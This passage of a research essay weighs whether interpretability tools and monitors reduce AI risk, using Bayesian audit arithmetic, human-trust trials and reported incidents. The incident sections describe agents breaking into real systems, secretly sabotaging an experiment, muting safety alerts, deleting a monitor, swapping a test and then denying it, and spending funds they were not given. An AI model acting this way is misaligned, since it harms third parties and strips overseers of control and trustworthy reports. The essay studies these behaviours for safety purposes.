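| Fabricated facts | Supported | Activations help to predict which claims are false, at least in one small model |
| Reckless persistence on a task | Plausible | One internal signal rises under pressure, but an alarm also has to ignore honest effort |
| Honest mistakes | Out of reach | The model doesn't represent the mistake as a mistake |
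| Excess permissions and faulty sandboxes | Out of reach | The cause is outside the model |
| Behaviour that spreads between agents | Plausible | An agent may represent its own cheating, but not its spread |
| Harms from many individually harmless uses | Out of reach | No single conversation contains the harm |

### Problems inside the model

The tools work best on requests for dangerous help, because all four conditions hold there. Probes do about as well as text classifiers that need far more compute, and they can react before the model finishes its reply. Their main weakness is that they lack context. For example, a probe can detect that somebody wants to break into a server, but not whether they own it.

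A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as a code word. It is harder to catch than a hidden objective that affects many conversations, because most of the tools read activations, and the backdoor may exist only in the weights until the trigger appears. A probe on live traffic could still react when an attacker used the trigger, if it had been trained to detect the behaviour that follows. Nearly all the successes in finding hidden objectives involve planted ones, and finding a serious one that nobody had planted would justify a better verdict on the tools.

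The tools are well suited to detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Ordinary test prompts are enough to produce the signal, and an audit before release leaves time to discount misleading results. However, researchers still have no written record to check the tool against.

A model that fails a task on purpose presumably represents something that an incapable model doesn't, such as the right answer or the intention to fail. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with deception probes support this. But some models also write their plans down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI company, where it objected to a training experiment. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would appear to succeed while changing nothing. Its written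 reasoning in the published example included the decision to "intervene subtly", which a monitor could have caught without reading activations.

Goodfire's probes for fabricated facts worked well enough on Gemma 3 12B to guide corrections. They probably work best when the model is uncertain. If an error appeared many times in the training data, the model may represent it as true, so the probe would have little to detect.

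Reckless persistence means continuing a task by taking harmful or unauthorised actions after legitimate routes have failed. Anthropic's interpretability team found a pattern in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it labelled "desperation". According to Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated*, the pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. A monitor could watch for it after repeated failures. But an agent making a legitimate attempt at a hard problem might show the same pattern. Coding agents often fail during routine work, so the monitor's usefulness depends on how often it would interrupt that work.

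### Problems outside the model, or between models

When a model makes an honest mistake, it has no internal representation of the error for a tool to find. A probe for uncertainty may catch some errors, but models make many mistakes with high confidence.

Interpretability may be more useful after a mistake, for finding out whether the model recognised the harm. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and proceeds. In one of their simulations, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a list of assets. The model deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, but never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. If activations showed that the model had also recognised the fraud in the first run, the developer would need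 to change how it acts when it recognises fraud. If they didn't, better instructions about suspicious payments might be enough.

Excess permissions and faulty sandboxes are flaws in the software around the model. A model may represent them once it discovers that it can reach the internet, but an engineer can find the open connection sooner by testing for it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

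Agents that work together might also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Anthropic built a simulation in which a model could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. Anthropic links those attacks to the training, so they are not evidence that the notes spread the behaviour.

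An audit that tests agents one at a time will miss an agent that cheats only after it sees another agent cheat, because nothing in the audit triggers the cheating. A monitor on every agent might do better, especially if it stopped the first cheat before other agents saw it. If the agents influence one another through text, a developer can also read their messages to trace which agent copied which. An activation monitor would be worth adding if it recognised cheats that look like legitimate work in those messages.

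The last row covers harms that come from many decisions combined. Suppose thousands of companies use an honest purchasing assistant, and it recommends the same excellent supplier to all of them. The supplier's competitors close and prices rise. Every recommendation was sound when the assistant made it, so no conversation contained anything to flag, and somebody would have to look at the market to detect the harm.

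### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by the following day had found three cases of unauthorised access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

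All three cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

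The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Anthropic therefore found the incidents by searching text, months after the earliest one occurred.

Anthropic later applied interpretability tools to a question that the text left open. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took this at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic instead concluded in its 9 September assessment that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way.

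Behavioural experiments provided most of the evidence for this change. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. It abandoned publishing only after an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet.

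The tools gave a hint that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about whether it was in a simulation. It explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these, the natural language autoencoder described the environment as real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. Anthropic also used a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, against 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

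A second result is even harder to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was arguing for carrying on, and the autoencoder may only have been describing that argument. Anthropic ran a useful check on the research model and found no reliable sign of rationalising in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Those answers contained no argument for continuing, however, so the check does not rule out the simpler explanation that the autoencoder was describing the argument.

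### Could a monitor have stopped them?

Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 and didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, which left time to intervene. Anthropic tested how several existing monitors would have responded to the transcripts.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-misuse classifiers, scoring only Claude's actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
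| Claude Code's check on each proposed action | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Language model reviewing actions and written reasoning afterwards | About 1% flagged | About 50% | Flagged, but probably only because the model mentioned the harm |
| The same review without the written reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not given | Nothing flagged |

The scores in the top row come from what Anthropic calls a probe classifier, apparently an activation probe like those it uses to detect other kinds of misuse. The classifier flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. That is unsurprising, because the assigned task was hacking. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cyber evaluations because they would flag the legitimate exercise too. To stop only the real attacks, a monitor would have had to distinguish a real company from a fictional one.

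The autoencoder's "this is real" signal might help with that distinction, but Anthropic found it by studying a transcript it already knew was important. To use the signal as an alarm, the company would have to measure how often it also appears in exercises that really are simulated. It would also need a method that takes less compute than an autoencoder, such as a probe trained on the autoencoder's output, to monitor runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

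Someone with authority to end a run would then have had to use that probe live during exercises in an outside company's environment. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely, so it had little reason to build this probe.

Anthropic believes that a simpler measure, isolating the environments as intended, would have prevented the incidents. Another, removing Mythos 5's reasoning from the reviewer's input, would have raised the flag rate from about 1% to 50%, because claims about a simulation in that reasoning had led the reviewer not to flag the behaviour. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It reliably catches the behaviour in these transcripts, but because it was built with hindsight,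 this is weak evidence that it would catch the next unfamiliar failure.

The Opus 4.7 case shows the limits of looking for hidden knowledge. The model openly wrote that its target was a real website. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, apparently because the site was reachable and had the right name. A probe that detects doubts about whether a situation is real would have given a monitor only what the model had already written. In replays, a firm note prohibiting access stopped the attack every time.

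### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it shouldn't have, got around tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to avoid limits on its own tools.

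In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system had marked the tip as spam. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anybody. If so, a deception probe might well have given a low score.

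In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This looks like an honest mistake. Software that held every outgoing form for approval would have prevented both cases without having to judge the model's intent.

An internal alarm seems more promising for cases where Claude worked around a restriction, since Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence. It would have had to run outside evaluations too, because one case arose while a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work. It could also have missed cases where the model did not recognise a boundary. For instance, a state agency's dashboard gave every visitor a token, and Mythos 5 used one to query the database without paying.

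### OpenAI's cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most date from May or June, but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

On 18 June, one OpenAI agent was looking for public data on spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the normal route failed, it found a vulnerability in a Medicare statistics service and reached internal files, but no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face break-in, and told the government on 10 September.

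A persistence probe might have reacted when the agent started looking for another way in. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have needed to run the probe on training and evaluation traffic in June and connect it to software that could pause the agent. A text monitor would have needed the same coverage.

In two other cases from June, the written reasoning already contained strong warning signs. One model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its reasoning had included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. Another model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it, after its reasoning had included doubts about permission and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered that payment in September. A language model monitoring the reasoning in real time could plausibly have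 stopped both. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and blocked live internet access during both processes.

OpenAI was much quicker to detect the two cases in which agents weakened its own monitoring. It caught each one on the day it happened, 3 and 6 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Neither reached the severity level that would have stopped the work automatically.

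*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two agents that interfered with their monitoring. A researcher had told one, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, not to post in Slack while it searched for employee feedback. It applied this instruction to safety alerts and had a subagent empty the lists of people who received them. The monitor continued to record problems, but nobody received the alerts. The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitor while copying code from another project. It also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence, then told the user that it hadn't removed anything.

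A deception probe might have reacted to that denial, but by then the monitor was gone. Both agents had earlier considered whether to keep the monitoring, so either their reasoning or their activations could have provided a warning then. For an activation monitor to help, OpenAI would have to run it on the servers that run the model, where a coding agent can't edit it. It would also need to cover whatever the agent launches. OpenAI has seen several cases where its systems monitored an agent but not the new deployment the agent had started.

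OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. It plans to investigate by running paired tests, rerunning the agents from the same point, and probing their activations. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but a tendency to evade monitoring would call for retraining and more suspicion of the models' behaviour elsewhere.

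## What does a clean result show, and can the tools add risk?

When a developer searches a model with interpretability tools and finds nothing dangerous, that is some evidence that the model is safe. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the search would flag a model that has a serious flaw, and how often it would flag a model that has none.

### The arithmetic of a clean audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models like the one under audit have a serious hidden objective. The audit flags a share s of those models. This is its sensitivity, or recall counted over whole models. It also wrongly flags a share f of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean audit has the objective anyway is

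0.05(1 − s) / (0.05(1 − s) + 0.95(1 − f)).

If f is 10% and 500 of 10,000 such models have the objective, an audit with 50% sensitivity gives a clean result to 250 of those 500 and to 8,550 of the other 9,500. The chance that a model with a clean result has the objective is therefore 250 in 8,800, or about 2.8%. With 15% sensitivity, it is 425 in 8,975, or about 4.7%, barely below the 5% estimate before the audit.

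| Sensitivity | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |

At 10% sensitivity, the audit flags flawed and sound models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the chance that a model is flawed. Below 10%, a clean result slightly raises that chance. For a clean result to lower it to 1%, the audit would need a sensitivity of about 83%, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 98%.

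A clean audit can also add risk if it leads people to relax other precautions. Suppose the objective would cause a loss of 100, and the expected loss before the audit is 5. A clean result from an audit with 15% sensitivity lowers the expected loss to 4.7. If the developer then drops another safeguard because of that result, and the objective would now cause a loss of 120, the expected loss rises to 5.7, which is higher than before the audit.

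High sensitivity means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known, because a tool that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations would mention the secret word that the model had learned. For one small model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of versions with a different secret word. This partly explains why the tool had seemed unusually good at detecting "book".

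The tool's stated confidence may not help separate hits from false alarms. In an example from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle gave 100% confidence for both of its answers, although oracles identify the secret word only some of the time.

### Sensitivity to a flaw that nobody planted

Researchers usually estimate sensitivity by planting flaws, as in an auditing game. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model scores better on the public version of a test than on equivalent versions. It added artificial advantages of known size to the data. With only 100 source questions, the audit never detected advantages of ten percentage points or less, and detected a twenty-point advantage 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small would have been almost worthless, and nobody could have known that from the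 result alone.

Auditors looking for hidden objectives can run the same kind of check, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a real one. An audit's average sensitivity can also differ greatly from its sensitivity to a particular kind of objective. If an audit catches 90% of one kind of planted objective and 10% of another, and the researchers planted equal numbers of each, its measured sensitivity is 50%. If any real objective would be of the second kind, a clean result in the worked case would leave the estimate at 5%, not lower it to 2.8%.

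Small changes in a tool can matter just as much. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model represents as false. They tested a probe on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If those rates applied to the worked case, a clean result would cut the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.3%. But an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting. A report that "our probe detected no lie" would therefore be much stronger evidence from the newer probe than from the earlier ones.

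Even the better probe only helps if the auditor asks about the right goal. An auditor who asks the purchasing assistant whether it is trying to avoid shutdown may get an honest "no" and a correctly low score, and learn nothing about Ostrel. The probes also aren't designed to detect statements that are true but misleading. If the assistant justifies every Ostrel order by truthfully citing the firm's fast delivery, it has said nothing false for a probe to detect.

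An audit's sensitivity can also fall from one generation of models to the next. Suppose an audit catches half of one model's failures and finds ten, which means the model has about 20. If the audit catches only a tenth of the next model's failures and again finds ten, that model has about 100, but the auditor might conclude that nothing had changed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows the same effect in a toy model, where the audited level of alignment stays roughly flat while the true level falls, because detection weakens as the models grow. Whether real audits weaken in this way is unknown, but the paper describes it as plausible for behaviour that training has selected to evade them.

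### What the search covered

Barez and colleagues describe several reasons why a model may contain a dangerous mechanism even when a team finds none. The simplest is partial coverage. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. If the circuit were equally likely to be anywhere, and the team never missed one in the part it examined, the sensitivity would be 30%. In the worked case, a clean result would then lower the chance of a dangerous mechanism from 5% to 3.9%. Real coverage is much harder to quantify, and a dangerous mechanism may be more likely to be in the parts that current tools handle badly.

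A second gap is that a feature can have a sensible label without affecting the behaviour. The purchasing assistant might have a feature labelled "fair comparison of bids" that is active whenever it reads a tender, and still choose by the supplier's name. A feature with a harmless label can also affect the behaviour, so a team that checks only the features with suspicious labels will miss an "office furniture" feature that contributes to the supplier preference.

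Statistical tests can remove some misleading features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of features that resemble the originals statistically but have no link of their own to the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. With this method a researcher can state, for example, that at most 10% of 129 discoveries are false. This helps an auditor judge the features a tool finds, but not estimate how many real features the search missed. The test also doesn't replace switching a feature off to see whether the behaviour changes.

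A circuit may also be incomplete even if it reproduces a behaviour on every test case. Suppose a path from prices to recommendations accounts for all of the assistant's choices in 200 test orders. A second path, from the supplier's name, might affect the recommendation only when two bids are nearly equal, and the test orders might include no such pair. Barez and colleagues also warn about backup pathways. A team could remove a circuit for deception and declare the problem solved, but another part of the network could then produce the same behaviour.

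Even careful explanations of a model can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A 2025 paper found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. Explanations of these small networks needed two rounds of correction, so a first explanation of a frontier model deserves some caution.

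Barez and colleagues propose that a team reporting a negative finding state what it examined, which tools it used, and what those tools can't detect. For example, a team should report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that the model has no deception circuit. For the purchasing assistant, an auditor might write, "Among the 1,000 most active features on 500 office orders, we found none that causes the assistant to favour a supplier." A hospital that reads this can see that the audit didn't cover orders like its own. The statement doesn't give the search's sensitivity, so the hospital would also need to know how often the same search finds a planted preference.

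Precise wording matters more once clean results have commercial value. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) of Lexsi Labs want certifiers, insurers and buyers to use evidence from inside models. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. They note that someone can manipulate SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input affects a decision, so that it credits harmless inputs and hides the model's use of a sensitive one such as race.

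Live monitors have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector that stops working doesn't produce an error message. Likewise, a monitor built on features that no longer track the right concept raises no alerts, so a week without alerts could mean either that the model behaved well or that the monitor failed.

### Do explanations make people trust faulty models?

A tool's explanation could make the person reading it less careful. The best evidence comes from trials in which people made decisions with advice from an AI model, and some also saw an explanation.

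Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the main experiments, everyone who was given a model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs became better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its good predictions. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this formula corrected the error less than people who saw only the prediction.

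The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the difference nearly vanished when people saw an on-screen note that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected the error better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. An audit team could easily adopt both precautions, for instance by having a researcher judge a transcript before reading the autoencoder's description of it.

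Regulators were relying on clinicians to review the logic of medical AI, which the US Food and Drug Administration had urged developers to make transparent. A 2023 trial tested this safeguard with 457 hospital clinicians. They diagnosed patients from case notes and chest X-rays with advice from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation, a heat map, highlighted irrelevant features, such as bone density, instead of the lungs.

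According to The Hospitalist, clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, so the explanations did little to protect the clinicians but didn't make matters worse. The explanation maps showed the fault plainly, but most of the loss in accuracy remained because clinicians didn't recognise the fault or act on it. A hospital would have been less safe if it had relied on the maps instead of testing the model beforehand.

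Newer trials have mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice overall, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. That is a net benefit if the AI is usually right and all mistakes do about the same harm. In a safety audit, the harm from wrongly accepting one "all clear" could far outweigh the benefit of accepting many correct ones.

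Experience sometimes helps people resist wrong AI suggestions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to a wrong suggestion. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time, and people with experience 36.9%. But the experienced group switched most often when shown bar charts, 59.0% of the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on teaching decisions. Wrong suggestions led both groups into wrong answers, whether the AI gave only a label, explained its reasoning or highlighted the relevant text. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and online participants 75.5%.

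The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each, with different kinds of help from GPT-4.

| Help from GPT-4 | Change in accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
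| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was wrong too. Step-by-step reasoning gave doctors something to check, while the list apparently made a wrong first choice look well considered. Part of the benefit arose because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 65% when it wrote a list and only its first choice counted. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still found an advantage for the step-by-step format. Another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant effect.

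Heat maps seem to add less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map of the important areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

Showing people the underlying evidence may be better than showing them an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may prefer to check the evidence. An auditor could similarly read the passages on which a feature is active, not just the feature's label.

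Activation verbalisers might also make auditors slower to call a result inconclusive, because they return fluent text whether or not the activations contain a clear answer. AI advice had a similar effect in five experiments described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. They also gave more wrong answers and felt more confident, and paying them for accuracy helped only partly.

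None of these trials involved safety researchers or an audit of a model's goals. Safety researchers may do better because they know their tools' weaknesses and have more time. But the clinicians were specialists too, at least in reading patients' cases. False leads from steering and behavioural summaries also sidetracked the AI agents in AuditBench.

### Attackers, capabilities and lost time

Published research on a model's internals can also help people who want to misuse the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a paper that identifies the circuit a model uses to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker with access to the model could search for requests that don't activate that circuit. If a developer reveals which features its monitor tracks, an attacker can try to avoid activating them.

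How much harm this adds depends on what the attacker could already do. Someone with the weights of an open model can remove its filters, and further training can often undo its refusals, so a map of the refusal circuit may only save them some effort. An attacker can't see a closed model's activations, but might develop an attack on a similar open model and hope it transfers. Barez and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how they work, and giving developers time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. They oppose restricting the research, because openness also lets outsiders discover that a safeguard doesn't work.

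Better understanding of models can also speed up capabilities progress, as Segerie warned. If this brings stronger models to customers sooner, the extra risk counts toward K, the harm that using a tool adds. Nobody has a good estimate of this extra risk.

The time and money these tools take are easier to see. Barez and colleagues say that training the networks for one kind of circuit tracing can take thousands of GPU-hours on a 9-billion-parameter model, and they consider the method intractable for frontier models. They suggest that anyone planning a large investment first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere.

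In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the team looking for models that deliberately underperformed decided not to use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers tried the method after the game and couldn't agree on whether it would have helped. On the test questions, the most active feature in an ordinary model concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. An auditor might have mistaken this for a sign of deliberate underperformance.

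A developer can reduce this downside by choosing simpler tools. In the talk on his team's change of direction, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

### One layer among several

An unreliable tool can still be worth using. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that combining checks from inside and outside a model can be more robust than using either alone. Nuclear engineers follow the same principle, called defence in depth, when they add surveillance and emergency systems to a reactor they already expect to run safely.

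The principle works only if the layers fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but if they always fail together it is 10%, the same as with one technique.

Even a small overlap between the layers' failures removes most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose one model in 100 hides its objective well enough to defeat every layer. However many layers the developer adds, the chance that they all fail can't fall below 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent layers.

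The same problem affects a pair of clean results. If behavioural tests with 50% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate find nothing in the model with a 5% chance of a hidden objective, that chance falls to 2.8%. If an interpretability audit with the same two rates also finds nothing, how much this adds depends on how often the audit catches objectives that the tests miss. The table assumes that false alarms in the two checks are independent.

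| Share of objectives missed by the tests that the audit catches | Chance of a hidden objective after two clean results |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (independent misses) | 1.6% |
| 15% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% |

The audit's overall sensitivity is 50% in every row. In the lower rows, the audit mostly catches objectives that the tests already found, so it adds little to the tests.

Interpretability tools and behavioural tests can share blind spots. If both use the same prompts, neither will expose a backdoor whose trigger isn't among them. A language model often both labels the features an interpretability tool finds and reads the transcripts from behavioural tests, so one mistake can affect both. Activation verbalisers are usually copies of the model whose activations they describe. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates that, under its assumptions, an internal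 audit of one AI agent by another of the same family catches 3.0% of faults on average, and none in two of the four classes of fault. These figures don't measure real audits.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Standard training methods, such as learning from human feedback, shared almost all of their weaknesses with each other. Representation engineering, which they chose to represent interpretability, had a different pattern of weaknesses. They concluded that such methods are an important part of a layered defence. They call their ratings exploratory and based them on theoretical judgement, and some look generous. For example, they saw no evidence that representation engineering significantly reduces performance, but steering a model during use has since greatly reduced its accuracy in at least one experiment.

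Test results showing that checks fail independently are better evidence, and Anthropic has some for misuse, from its tests of a probe paired with a text classifier. But there, people asking for help with weapons were trying to get past the system, and the model did not help hide their requests. A model with a hidden objective may itself try to defeat every check. Dung and Mai rate both representation engineering and the standard training methods as vulnerable to models that become deceptive early in training. The layers are therefore most likely to fail together against a deceptive model, which is the case where developers most want a second check.

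## What evidence would show that a tool has reduced risk?

The most convincing evidence would be a trial in which some customers' models run with the tool, others run without it, and the customers with the tool suffer less harm. No developer or vendor appears to have published such a trial for an interpretability tool. Most published results support weaker claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

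| Level of evidence | What researchers must show | Example for the purchasing assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real signal | The tool measures something in the model | Subtracting the "Ostrel direction" changes recommendations, and subtracting random directions doesn't |
| Known cases | The tool flags flaws that researchers already know about, with few false alarms | A probe flags most assistants with a planted preference and few fair ones |
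| Better than the baseline | People find more with the tool than with the best alternative, at equal effort | Auditors with the tool beat auditors who spend the same week swapping suppliers' names |
| Changed decision | Somebody acts differently because of the tool | The developer delays the release and retrains the assistant |
| Less harm | The new decision reduces the loss | Customers overpay less |

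Medicine has used a similar scale for decades. In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out six levels at which a diagnostic test can succeed. They asked whether the test works technically, distinguishes sick people from healthy ones, changes the doctor's diagnosis, changes the treatment, improves patients' outcomes, and benefits society enough to justify its cost.

A medical test can pass several of these levels without helping patients. In a British trial of about 200,000 women, yearly blood tests for ovarian cancer, followed by scans if the results looked worrying, found more cancers at an early stage. But results published in 2021 showed that screening had not significantly reduced deaths from the disease. An audit tool could fail in the same way if it finds flaws earlier but the developer's fixes don't last.

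A positive result at the top of the scale makes some lower levels less important. If a good trial shows that customers overpay less, the buyer doesn't need to know whether the tool's feature labels were accurate, but this still matters to the developer, who can't tell whether the result will hold for the next model without knowing why the tool worked.

AuditBench, Pando and CHIVE all compare tools with a baseline, which many demonstrations do not, but none of them tracks what a developer does with the findings.

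### Five studies worth running

| Study | Comparison | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind audit | Flawed models and sound ones | Share flagged in each group |
| Trial of audit teams | Teams with the tool and teams without it, at equal effort | Flaws found and correctly explained |
| Registered predictions | Forecasts made with the tool and forecasts from behavioural tests alone | Accuracy after release |
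| Replay of an incident | Logs from before the incident and ordinary logs from the same weeks | Warning time and false alarms |
| Randomised monitoring | Traffic on which the monitor can act and traffic on which it runs silently | Confirmed harm |

In a blind audit, the auditors shouldn't know how many of the models have flaws. If they know that every model has one, they will keep looking until they find something, and the researchers will learn nothing about false alarms. The models without flaws also need extra training, or auditors could identify the flawed ones just by noticing that somebody had altered them. A developer might train 20 purchasing assistants to favour a supplier and 20 others to adopt a harmless habit, such as a more formal tone. The main weakness is that researchers planted all 20 preferences, as in other auditing games.

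A trial of audit teams assigns the tool at random and gives the other teams the same time and budget to spend on other methods. It needs a lot of audits. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

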